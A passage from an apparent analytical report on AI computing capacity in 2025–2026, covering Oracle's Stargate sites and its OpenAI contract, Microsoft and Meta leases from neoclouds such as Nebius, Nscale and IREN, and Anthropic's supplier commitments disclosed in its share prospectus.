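Oracle has an obvious interest in making this claim, but OpenAI had already said much the same. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run so far. Stargate is the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. It has three sites in Texas, but only Abilene could have been running in time. The Shackelford County site had no IT power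 online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, and the Milam County site was still a steel frame in April.

A run of that size would have taken up a large part of the campus. If the chips were GB200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 250,000 H100s, roughly sixteen times the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B. Until the spring of 2026, Abilene had only about 100,000 GPUs, so Astra's training either used nearly all of the first two buildings or began late enough to use the next ones as well.

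Neither company has said that all of the training took place at Abilene. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research vice-president, tied the figure of 100,000 GPUs to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. Astra then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI credits both stages for the model's abilities. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites than pretraining because it consists largely of running the model repeatedly on separate tasks.

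OpenAI could have run the second stage, the experiments that preceded the run, or the older models that helped to supervise it at sites other than Abilene. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, with Microsoft, as a user of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, which had about 370,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, nearly three times Abilene's capacity at the time. OpenAI has not said how long the run took, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of its R&D compute Oracle supplied.

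The two companies' statements are still better evidence than exists for any neocloud. They establish that Oracle hosted at least the pretraining of one of the most capable models of 2026. Smaller jobs had run at Abilene from the beginning. ETCentric's *OpenAI and Oracle Confirm $30B Annual Data Center Contract* quotes OpenAI as saying in July 2025, a month after the first racks arrived, that it was already doing some of its training work there.

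### The $300 billion contract

In the summer of 2025 Oracle disclosed a deal worth $30 billion a year from 2028 without naming the customer, and within days reporters identified the customer as OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Turns out OpenAI is the customer behind Oracle's mysterious $30 billion cloud deal*. That September the Wall Street Journal reported a much larger sum, $300 billion over about five years starting in 2027. The capacity was 4.5 GW, the same as in July. SiliconANGLE (2025) connects the contract to the $317 billion that Oracle had just added to its backlog in a single quarter, from deals with three customers.

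Spread evenly, $300 billion comes to $60 billion a year. This is about what 4.5 GW of today's chips would cost to rent. At Abilene, each GPU takes up about 2,060 watts of IT power, so:

4.5 GW ÷ 2,060 W ≈ 2.2 million GPUs

$60 billion ÷ (2.2 million GPUs × 8,760 hours) ≈ $3.10 per GPU-hour

Epoch AI assumed $3 an hour for a Blackwell chip when it checked CoreWeave's revenue, which is close to the price implied by the $300 billion contract. The comparison is rough, because the later sites will have newer chips and won't all open on the first day. But it suggests that the $300 billion pays for a very large number of chips at an ordinary price.

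In a September fact sheet, Oracle (2025) named new sites in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, plus one in the Midwest. According to Epoch AI, Oracle will own the hardware at five of the seven US Stargate sites: Abilene, Shackelford County, Doña Ana County, Port Washington in Wisconsin and Saline Township in Michigan. SoftBank will own it at the other two, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio.

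It isn't clear whether Abilene counts towards the 4.5 GW, but the sizes of Oracle's four other sites suggest that it doesn't. Those sites should draw 6.9 GW in total. At Shackelford, 2 GW of site power supports 1.4 GW of IT power. At that ratio, the four sites would have about 4.8 GW of IT power, enough to account for the 4.5 GW without Abilene. IntuitionLabs also describes the 4.5 GW as capacity beyond the Abilene campus.

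The contract's five-year term had not begun when OpenAI trained Astra, so the $300 billion covers capacity in later years. It does not measure how much of OpenAI's training Oracle hosts now.

Oracle's total backlog was $664 billion at the end of August 2026, according to its quarterly results. If that includes the whole $300 billion from OpenAI, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of the backlog. Hilary Maxson, Oracle's finance chief, told investors that about half the backlog, or some $330 billion, should become revenue within 36 months. A year earlier the backlog was $455.3 billion, and Oracle expected 10% of it to become revenue within 12 months and another 25% in the two years after that, according to the filing quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years*. The amount due within three years has roughly doubled, from about $160 billion.

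Oracle's revenue forecast puts a rough limit on how much of its backlog is due within one year. The company expects revenue of at least $90 billion for the fiscal year to May 2027 and earned $19.3 billion of it in the first quarter, which leaves about $71 billion for the other three. Adding one more quarter at a slightly higher level gives around $100 billion for the twelve months after August 2026. That total covers all of Oracle's businesses, including sales that were never in the backlog, so probably no more than 15% of the backlog is due within a year.

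Oracle signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts in the summer quarter, and Maxson said they would produce no revenue before fiscal 2028. Some of the new customers will pay in advance or bring their own hardware. If customers bring their own chips, a count of Oracle's chips would leave out some of the computing it hosts.

### Can Oracle pay for it and build it in time?

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, or about $38 billion per GW of IT power. At that rate, 4.5 GW would cost about $170 billion. The landlords would pay for some of this, but Oracle has to buy the chips, the most expensive part, before OpenAI's payments arrive.

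S&P downgraded Oracle in July 2026 to the edge of a junk rating, according to IntuitionLabs. In the quarter to August, Oracle's capital spending of $28.5 billion left it with free cash flow (the cash the business generates minus what it spends on equipment and buildings) of −$5.4 billion, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) reports from Oracle's securities filing. Early payments from customers almost certainly made that figure slightly better than it would otherwise have been, since Oracle's operations brought in $23 billion of cash on revenue of only $19.3 billion. Like CoreWeave, Oracle is getting its customers to finance part of the construction, and it expects them to cover up to $25 billion of this year's capital spending.

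Oracle responded to these doubts on 20 November, saying it had secured all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract. It called itself the first hyperscaler to be fully funded for "this investment cycle" and dismissed in advance any media reports to the contrary. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, notes that Oracle posted the statement one minute after the US stock market closed and didn't say which reports it meant. Oracle had raised the $20 billion earlier that month by selling bonds and shares.

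The claim is plausible, but Oracle's funding includes vendor financing, which is credit from suppliers that it still has to repay. Oracle expects its free cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027.

The statement also has no bearing on whether OpenAI can pay. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was almost $50 billion in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. That is less than the average yearly bill from Oracle alone, and OpenAI has also promised Microsoft $250 billion and Amazon $38 billion. But its revenue has doubled since February, and it raised $122 billion from investors in March. The contract looked unrealistic when OpenAI signed it, because its revenue was then $10 billion to $12 billion a year. OpenAI's ability to pay now seems to depend on its revenue growing for a few more years.

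If OpenAI fell short, Oracle would have to find other customers. Magouyrk offered some evidence that it could. Oracle rented out every GPU whose contract ended in the summer quarter, to new or existing customers, at a price 20% higher than before, although most of those chips were at least four years old. Overall, 97.9% of its GPUs were in use. These figures count against the common fear that AI chips become worthless within a few years. But Oracle was renting out a limited number of old chips during a shortage. If the largest buyer in the market defaulted, Oracle might have to rent out two million chips at once, probably when demand had weakened.

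Construction may be the more immediate problem. Crusoe finished the first two Abilene buildings in 12 months, faster than any other project the research firm Cleanview has measured. But Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* argues that Stargate as a whole is now slower and more expensive to build than its rivals' projects. The developers are building 6.8 GW of their own power generation because they can't wait for the grid, so each site also needs a power station approved and built.

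In September 2026 Oracle issued a force majeure notice for the New Mexico campus, citing possible power delays, but maintained that the project was on schedule. Force majeure means events outside a company's control that may excuse it from a deadline. Oracle plans to power the site with fuel cells and was still seeking an air permit for them that month. In Wisconsin it was still arranging a grid supply with the local regulator.

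Magouyrk told investors that neither site would affect Oracle's forecasts for the fiscal year to May 2027. This assurance is narrow, because Epoch AI doesn't expect either campus to be complete until the end of 2028. Oracle had earlier given a broader one, telling The Register that there had been "no delays to any sites required to meet our contractual commitments", in a statement reproduced in Briefly's *Oracle insists its $300B contract with OpenAI is on schedule*. A force majeure notice doesn't strictly contradict that statement, but a company has little reason to send one if it is sure of its dates.

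Shackelford, 20 km from the Abilene campus, should be an earlier test of whether Oracle can repeat what it did there. Vantage, the developer, is constructing ten buildings, which Epoch AI projects will have 1,400 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 3.6 million H100s. That is about twice as much computing per MW as at Abilene, because the chips will be newer. Oracle said in November that Shackelford had all its permits and that racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would be handed over in the coming weeks.

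Plans can also change because the customer changes its mind. OpenAI and Oracle had intended to expand Abilene by another 600 MW but dropped the expansion in March 2026, and OpenAI directed the capacity to other sites. Microsoft then made an agreement with Crusoe for 900 MW on the adjacent land.

### Crusoe as builder and as cloud provider

Crusoe rents out AI chips through its own service, Crusoe Cloud, but at Abilene it only constructed the buildings. None of the roughly one million H100-equivalents there belong to Crusoe Cloud, so OpenAI's training at Abilene counts toward Oracle's share of the total rather than the neoclouds'. Know-your-customer rules also concern the company that sells the computing, in this case Oracle, rather than the builder.

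In June 2026 Crusoe announced 4.9 GW of contracted capacity, which includes both data centres for outside customers and Crusoe Cloud, according to a report on a Russian trade site, ServerNews' *Crusoe обеспечит Meta✴ 1,6 ГВт новых мощностей ЦОД* (2026). Crusoe didn't say how much belongs to each business. Later that month Meta agreed to take 1.6 GW at Crusoe sites in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri, for an undisclosed sum. The announcement left open which company will supply the chips. Crusoe will again be only the builder if Meta installs its own, but could become one of the largest neoclouds if it supplies them itself.

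Some of the contracted capacity may not appear on time. Crusoe had been working with the energy company Tallgrass on a 1.8 GW campus in Cheyenne, Wyoming, but stopped construction in June at the request of its unnamed customer, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

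## Microsoft and Meta as tenants of Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and IREN

Between September 2025 and March 2026, Meta and Microsoft agreed to six contracts to rent computing capacity from four much smaller neoclouds: Nebius, an Amsterdam company that split off from the Russian search firm Yandex; Nscale, a British start-up backed by Nvidia; Lambda; and the former Bitcoin miner IREN. Epoch AI estimates that Meta already owned chips equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025.

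### Why companies with huge fleets rent

Microsoft and Meta seem to rent from these companies mainly because buildings with electricity are scarce. When Nebius announced its first contract with Meta in November 2025, its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, told shareholders that only Nebius's available capacity limited the size of the deal (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He planned to have that capacity running within three months, far sooner than Meta could have built a large data centre.

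The rented capacity supplements a much larger building programme. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) puts the company's capital spending at $45.2 billion for a single quarter. At their full rates, Microsoft's contracts with Nebius and IREN would cost about $5.4 billion a year.

Renting also leaves most of the borrowing to the neocloud. Nebius (2025) planned to finance its Microsoft contract with cash from the deal and debt secured against it, on terms "enhanced by the credit quality of the counterparty". As with CoreWeave's contract-backed loan, the tenant's creditworthiness lowers the interest rate. IREN agreed to buy about $5.8 billion of equipment from Dell for its own Microsoft contract. Microsoft's advance payment was 20% of the contract's value, or about $1.9 billion, so IREN had to fund the rest itself.

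The neocloud also keeps the ageing chips. Nebius depreciates its computing equipment over five years, and its large contracts last about as long, so Microsoft can leave at roughly the time the chips' book value reaches zero. The chips may still earn money after that, as Oracle's four-year-old GPUs do, but Nebius bears the risk that they won't.

These financial motives probably matter less than they first appear. According to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in the autumn of 2026 that late deliveries by neoclouds had held down its spending on AI infrastructure, and Microsoft cut its capital spending forecast for the year by $5 billion. Ordinary rent would not count as capital spending, but Microsoft's figure includes finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules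 treat much like purchases, so some of the neocloud capacity seems to end up on Microsoft's books.

Nebius's customers have begun to pay in advance, as CoreWeave's and Oracle's have. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) reports that prepayments on qualifying contracts that Nebius signed in the third quarter of 2026 covered more than 100% of the related capital spending, up from 50–60% a quarter earlier. These customers may not include Microsoft or Meta. Still, a customer that pays the whole cost of the equipment up front isn't renting to save cash, so it presumably wants the building, the power and the early start.

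### What the tenants have to pay for

The contracts combine firm commitments with amounts that may never become payable.

| Contract | Announced | Firm commitment | Possible extra | Sites and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius and Microsoft | September 2025 | $17.4 billion, to 2031 | $2 billion, if Microsoft buys more | Vineland, New Jersey; reportedly over 100,000 GB300s |
| Nscale and Microsoft | October 2025 | $6.2 billion over five years for Norway; no total price | A further 700 MW in Texas, which Microsoft declined | Texas, Norway, England and Portugal; about 200,000 GB300s |
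| Lambda and Microsoft | November 2025 | "Multibillion-dollar", multi-year | None announced | Tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, including GB300s |
| IREN and Microsoft | November 2025 | $9.7 billion over about five years | None announced | Childress, Texas; GB300s in four buildings |
| Nebius and Meta | November 2025 | About $3 billion over five years | None announced | No site or chip count announced |
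| Nebius and Meta | March 2026 | $12 billion over five years | Up to $15 billion, if Nebius can't sell the capacity to others | Several sites; Vera Rubin chips |

The GB300 is a late version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

### Nebius

TechRadar's *Nebius and Microsoft to collaborate on multi-billion AI infrastructure agreement* takes the value of the Vineland contract from Nebius's filing with the US securities regulator. Nebius didn't announce the number of chips, but Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Microsoft would get more than 100,000 GB300s. The price fits that number. Spread over five years, $17.4 billion comes to $3.48 billion a year, and a survey that Epoch AI cites from August 2025 put the rent of a GB300 on a three-year contract at $3.96 an hour:

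$3.48 billion ÷ ($3.96 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 100,000 chips

The site should also have enough electricity for them. Converge Digest's *Nebius Inks $17.4B Deal with Microsoft for AI Infrastructure* says Nebius plans up to 300 MW there. If that is IT power, it could run about 135,000 GB300s.

Part of the Vineland site is late, and the research firm Aterio estimates that about 140 MW may slip into 2027. According to ServerNews, DataOne, the company constructing the buildings, had trouble getting permits for its original generators and then for the fuel cells it chose instead. In September 2026 regulators fined DataOne $1 million for running generators without permits. Nebius has since confirmed that the later New Jersey phases will open in the first half of 2027, and says the customer contracts remain in force. If the plan is still for 300 MW, Vineland could have had about 160 MW running by the end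 of 2026, enough for some 70,000 GB300s.

Nebius's revenue also suggests that it hasn't delivered all the contracted capacity. At full rate, the Microsoft contract and the first Meta contract would together bring in about $1.02 billion a quarter. Nebius's revenue from all its customers, including many start-ups and other businesses, was $981 million in the third quarter of 2026.

The second Meta contract has the largest headline value of the six. Nebius will supply Meta with $12 billion of dedicated capacity from early 2027. It intends to sell another $15 billion of capacity to other customers, and Meta must buy whatever is left over (Nebius, 2026). Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised Nebius, also describes Meta as having "committed to purchasing" this additional capacity. The arrangement resembles Nvidia's promises to pay for neocloud capacity that nobody else takes. Meta could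 pay between $12 billion and $27 billion, depending on how much of the additional capacity Nebius sells to others.

Headline totals tend to combine firm and non-firm commitments. S&P Global (2026) reports that Nebius has more than $45 billion in long-term agreements, led by Meta and Microsoft. The firm parts of the three contracts total $32.4 billion, so the headline figure must include most of Meta's non-firm $15 billion. Nebius had $38.7 billion of contracted service still to deliver at the end of September 2026.

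### Nscale, Lambda and IREN

Nscale's contracts with Microsoft involve the most chips. In October 2025, Nscale announced about 104,000 GB300s for Texas, 52,000 for Narvik in Norway, 23,000 for Loughton near London and 12,600 for Sines in Portugal. Together, these chips would be equivalent to about 485,000 H100s.

Microsoft has since withdrawn from some of its projects with Nscale. Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026) describes Loughton as a £2 billion project with Microsoft as its anchor tenant and no grid connection until the 2030s. Wheatley's *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026) reports that Microsoft pulled out in October 2026, which may endanger Nscale's plan to list its shares. In early November, 格隆汇's *微软已退出三个Nscale项目* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reported that Microsoft had left three Nscale projects.

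Another of the three may be the second stage in Texas, which Microsoft declined. Microsoft had never committed to it, and the agreement for the first stage continues, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026). Loughton accounted for only 12% of the chips in the original announcement. The optional 700 MW stage in Texas would have held another 300,000 GB300s at the first stage's ratio of chips to power, more than all four original sites combined. Nscale has therefore lost more of its expected growth than of its firm orders. It is unclear how many of the remaining chips are running.

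Lambda's contract is the hardest to size because "tens of thousands" of GPUs could mean 20,000 or 90,000. If all of them were GB300s, that would be about 50,000 to 230,000 H100-equivalents.

IREN disclosed a planned IT power of 200 MW for its four buildings at Childress, called Horizon 1 to 4. That is enough for up to about 90,000 GB300s, or 228,000 H100-equivalents. An equipment shortage delayed Horizon 1, which Microsoft accepted in August 2026. Satellite images from 21 October showed Horizon 4 without backup generators or cooling equipment, so it may not be ready by the end of the year.

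IREN's results suggest that it had not yet delivered most of the contract. At full rate, Microsoft would pay about $485 million a quarter. IREN's entire AI cloud business had revenue of $200 million in the quarter it reported in November, so Microsoft was paying for at most about 40% of the contracted capacity on average. IREN also postponed its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue to 2027.

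In November EconoTimes reported that Microsoft was reviewing its projects with IREN, Nebius and Nscale, dropping those it considered risky and weighing whether to sign new contracts. Shares in IREN and Nebius each fell by about 20% in one day. Other companies, including Oracle, have had similar problems. ServerNews gives an estimate that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 may slip to 2027 or later, mostly for lack of electricity. But Microsoft pays neoclouds largely for speed, so it has less reason to use them for the next round of sites if they wait for the same generators and grid connections as everyone else.

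### How much Meta was renting

Epoch AI estimates that Meta was using about 91,000 H100-equivalents of rented capacity at the end of 2025, with a range from zero to 279,000. The 91,000 figure is about 9% of the 996,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Little measurement went into this estimate. Epoch AI starts from the four deals that had become public in 2025, with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius. If Oracle's reported $20 billion contract lasts six years, they come to $7–8 billion a year. Most of that capacity had probably not started by December, so Epoch AI allows a 25% chance that none of it had. Otherwise, it assumes that Meta was spending at a rate of $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. It then divides the spending by a rental price. With the middle values, the calculation is:

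$1.06 billion ÷ ($1.34 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 90,000 H100-equivalents

The published median is slightly different because it comes from many random draws, not from one sum.

CoreWeave's accounts provide the best evidence that the deals started slowly. Epoch AI says its two largest customers in early 2026 were "almost certainly" Microsoft and OpenAI, and no other customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's full rate.

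The first Nebius contract could have started sooner. At Epoch AI's price, the contract's $0.6 billion a year would rent about 51,000 H100-equivalents. Volozh's three-month window ran until mid-February 2026, so anywhere from none to nearly all of that capacity could have been running at New Year. The uncertain start date alone could account for more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate.

Once all four deals reach their full rate, they should give Meta about 600,000 to 680,000 H100-equivalents at the same price. Neoclouds would provide a minority of this, since CoreWeave and Nebius account for about $2.9 billion of the deals' $7–8 billion a year, and Google and Oracle for the rest. For simplicity, Epoch AI assigns all of Meta's rented capacity to Meta Superintelligence Labs, but Meta could use some of it to recommend videos and advertisements, which would leave less for frontier training.

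### Who uses what Microsoft rents

Several companies can be involved before anyone runs a model on a neocloud's chips. At Vineland, DataOne constructs the building, Nebius installs and operates the chips, and Microsoft rents them. Microsoft can then use the chips for its own models and products, rent them to its Azure cloud customers, or supply them to OpenAI.

There is some evidence that Microsoft leases computing capacity for its own teams, for OpenAI and for Azure customers. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the Nebius chips were for Microsoft's internal teams, which were creating large language models and a consumer assistant. After ChatGPT's release, Microsoft leased from CoreWeave and Lambda because it needed capacity for OpenAI. Azure customers also use a lot of computing, partly to run OpenAI's models.

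The chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Azure customers differ from those it supplies to OpenAI, because OpenAI may be unable to redirect them to research. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from these services until 2026, and has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft may have needed up to about a quarter as much computing for these services as OpenAI had for itself. At the end of 2025 that would have been as much as 435,000 H100-equivalents, well above Abilene's capacity at the time. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI probably excludes this computing.

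Public descriptions of the contracts rarely show whether the capacity is for training alone or inference alone, and none of those cited here does. In the local news article *Nebius Secures $17.4B Microsoft Deal for AI Infrastructure in NJ*, Brexton (2025) says that the Vineland capacity is for "generative AI training and inference". Nebius itself promised only "dedicated capacity", a phrase it also used for Meta's 2026 contract. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) links that contract to Meta's effort to compete with "the industry's top frontier models". This suggests that training is part of the purpose, but serving models to users also requires chips.

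The companies have little reason to be more specific about what the tenant computes. Investors need to know how much a contract is worth and when the money will arrive, and neither depends on the workload. The tenant may also want to keep its research plans secret, and the neocloud may not know who the final user is. If Microsoft passes capacity on to someone else, Nebius's customer is still Microsoft, which matters for the customer-verification rules discussed later.

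This uncertainty greatly affects any count of neocloud training. Nebius, Nscale and IREN have agreed to supply Microsoft with about 900,000 H100-equivalents, many of them not yet running. This total excludes Lambda and Loughton. Microsoft isn't one of the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates. If it kept all of this capacity for its own models and Azure customers, the three contracts would add nothing to the neoclouds' share of those developers' computing, even if Microsoft trained large models on it. If it passed everything to OpenAI, they would add more than half as much computing as OpenAI had from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. The real figure is probably in between.

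## Anthropic's suppliers as shown in its share prospectus

Anthropic's contracts are much easier to trace than Microsoft's and Meta's leases because Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, and US law requires it to tell investors about its large obligations first. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the securities regulator on 26 October and followed it with several revisions, including *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

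By November, Anthropic had purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). It expected to pay $69.8 billion of this in the twelve months after September 2026.

### From two suppliers to ten

Amazon and Google probably supplied nearly all of Anthropic's computing capacity in 2025. This is inferred from the dates of its other supply contracts, because Anthropic doesn't seem to have published its 2025 spending by supplier. Its first contract with Microsoft dates from November 2025, but the minimum spending under it began only a year later, and its other large suppliers started in 2026. Amazon had opened Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana dedicated to Anthropic, with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, according to Introl's *Anthropic's $50B Infrastructure Pivot*. That is about 330,000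 H100-equivalents. Google supplied TPUs, the AI chips it develops with the chip company Broadcom.

Anthropic made most of its commitments to suppliers in 2026. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 2026 it had committed to at least $265.6 billion of purchases, up from $54.6 billion six months earlier. Leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet begun rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. After June, it added about $245 billion in minimum obligations.

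| Supplier | Sum | Period | Ways out | Who names the other in filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google | Anthropic only |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon | Both |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Serious breach, or parts that Microsoft hasn't delivered | Anthropic only |
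| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side from early 2027 | Both |
| Broadcom | Probably most of $125.2 billion in rent | Five years | Not reported | Both |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | Six years | Missed milestones or poor service | Both |
| Lambda | About $40 billion | Not reported | $34.9 billion ends if Lambda can't lease its site | Anthropic |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | Not reported | Akamai only |
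| CoreWeave | Undisclosed | From 2026 | Not reported | Neither |
| Fluidstack | Undisclosed | From 2026 | Not reported | Anthropic |

The three large clouds have the firmest contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that if Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Spread evenly over their terms, the three clouds' minimums come to about $34 billion a year. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts Google's minimum at $114.5 billion in the October filing. An amendment a week later raised it by $6.8 billion.

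Nscale's contract is far less certain. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to rent capacity for six years at a campus in West Virginia. Nscale plans to build 8 GW there and have the first 2 GW running in 2028, according to 李's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The $44.6 billion contract would pay for only a small part of that capacity. OpenAI's contract with Oracle comes to about $13 billion a year per GW, and at that rate Anthropic's $7.4 billion a year would rent less than 0.6 GW.

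Nscale also has to raise the money for the project. It has promised Anthropic only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company still had no committed funds for the project in mid-November. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $141 million. Microsoft's recent withdrawal from other Nscale projects may make the money harder to raise.

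The figure for Lambda comes from subtraction. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the October filing, of which $389.9 billion is with Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, leaving about $85 billion. Parekh (2026), summarising a leaked draft in *AI*, gives up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda together, so Lambda's part must be about $40 billion. The $34.9 billion that depends on a lease is presumably for a Texas data centre that Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, is developing. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) had reported that contract in August, citing one unnamed source.

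### Renting from SpaceX, a rival developer

SpaceX got its Colossus data centres, in and around Memphis, when it bought xAI. It still develops the Grok models, which compete with Claude. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by robonomics, in *SpaceX*. With about 730 hours in a month, the price is:

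$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour

OpenAI's contract with Oracle implies a price of about $3.10, so Anthropic seems to be paying roughly 70% more for capacity available immediately. Anthropic told investors that its short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

Anthropic soon rented more. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts the first agreements at up to $45 billion. By October the maximum total had risen to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything in December 2026. However, Zinner points out that Anthropic may never owe most of this. Neither company can cancel during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other. After that, either can cancel on 90 days' notice.

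Anthropic and SpaceX both have reasons to want that option. Anthropic could move to cheaper capacity when its long-term suppliers deliver, and SpaceX could take the chips back for Grok or rent them to someone who pays more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" because they also compete with it. SpaceX has the same motive and can leave its agreement much more easily than they can.

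For now Anthropic depends heavily on SpaceX for computing. In the third quarter of 2026 SpaceX received $5.03 billion from a customer it calls "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term computing for the same quarter, without naming the seller. It spent $9.86 billion in total on computing and infrastructure, so SpaceX probably accounted for about half. SpaceX's share of the capacity must have been smaller, because Anthropic paid a higher price for it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the expense helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

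Cape Fear Advisors expect SpaceX to be the first supplier that Anthropic drops. That makes sense on price, but spring 2027 looks early because Nscale's first capacity won't arrive until 2028 and Anthropic says customers already want more computing than it has. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue, and predicted that many neoclouds would fail. If they did, Anthropic would need SpaceX for longer. Musk has an interest in saying this, since SpaceX competes with them. The loan that CoreWeave is negotiating also suggests lenders will still finance contracts with strong customers.

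Much of the SpaceX capacity may be for inference. Soon after the first agreement, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown wrote in a post quoted by Techopedia that the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" within days. Anthropic could since have moved training there too, or it could have used Colossus to free its other suppliers' chips for research, in which case SpaceX would contribute to Anthropic's training without hosting any of it.

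### Is SpaceX a neocloud?

SpaceX is closer to being a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, than its rockets and satellites suggest. Customer B supplied 34.5%, or about $5 billion, of SpaceX's estimated $14.6 billion in third-quarter revenue. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at $9.5 billion, Anthropic's share would rise from 34.5% to 49%. Adding rent from Google, which also leases SpaceX capacity, could bring chip rental to more than half of revenue.

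Renting computing capacity to Anthropic looks very profitable for SpaceX. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX built its first two Colossus II clusters for $2.7 million per MW and could recover its investment in under a month. But that cost can't include the chips, since Abilene cost about $38 million per MW with chips included. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, 325,000 GPUs would cost $10 billion to $13 billion, or eight to ten months of Anthropic's original rent. That is still a very quick return, since Nebius writes off such equipment over five years.

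SpaceX nevertheless differs from CoreWeave and Nebius in ways that affect estimates of who hosts training. It has its own frontier models to train, and it can reclaim the capacity within months. If it did, the same chips would count as owned rather than rented. SpaceX therefore belongs in its own category, as Oracle does. Grouping it with the neoclouds would more than double their share of Anthropic's contracts.

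### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on clouds of any kind. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated data centres that other companies run for it.

An ordinary cloud customer pays one price for the use of a working computer. The cloud company finds the site and the power, buys the chips and runs everything. Anthropic Direct splits this purchase into parts:

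- A developer secures the land and electricity and constructs the building, which Anthropic commits to early.
- Anthropic leases chips for it later, when it knows better what it needs. Broadcom is its main partner for this and also offers to finance the rent.
- An operator keeps the site running. Anthropic names Fluidstack, which also rents out GPUs as a neocloud, as a provider of both development and operations.

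Anthropic first made the programme public in November 2025 with a $50 billion plan for data centres with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, which it said would open during 2026. The $50 billion is the whole investment, not the value of Fluidstack's contract. The first Anthropic Direct site opened in 2026.

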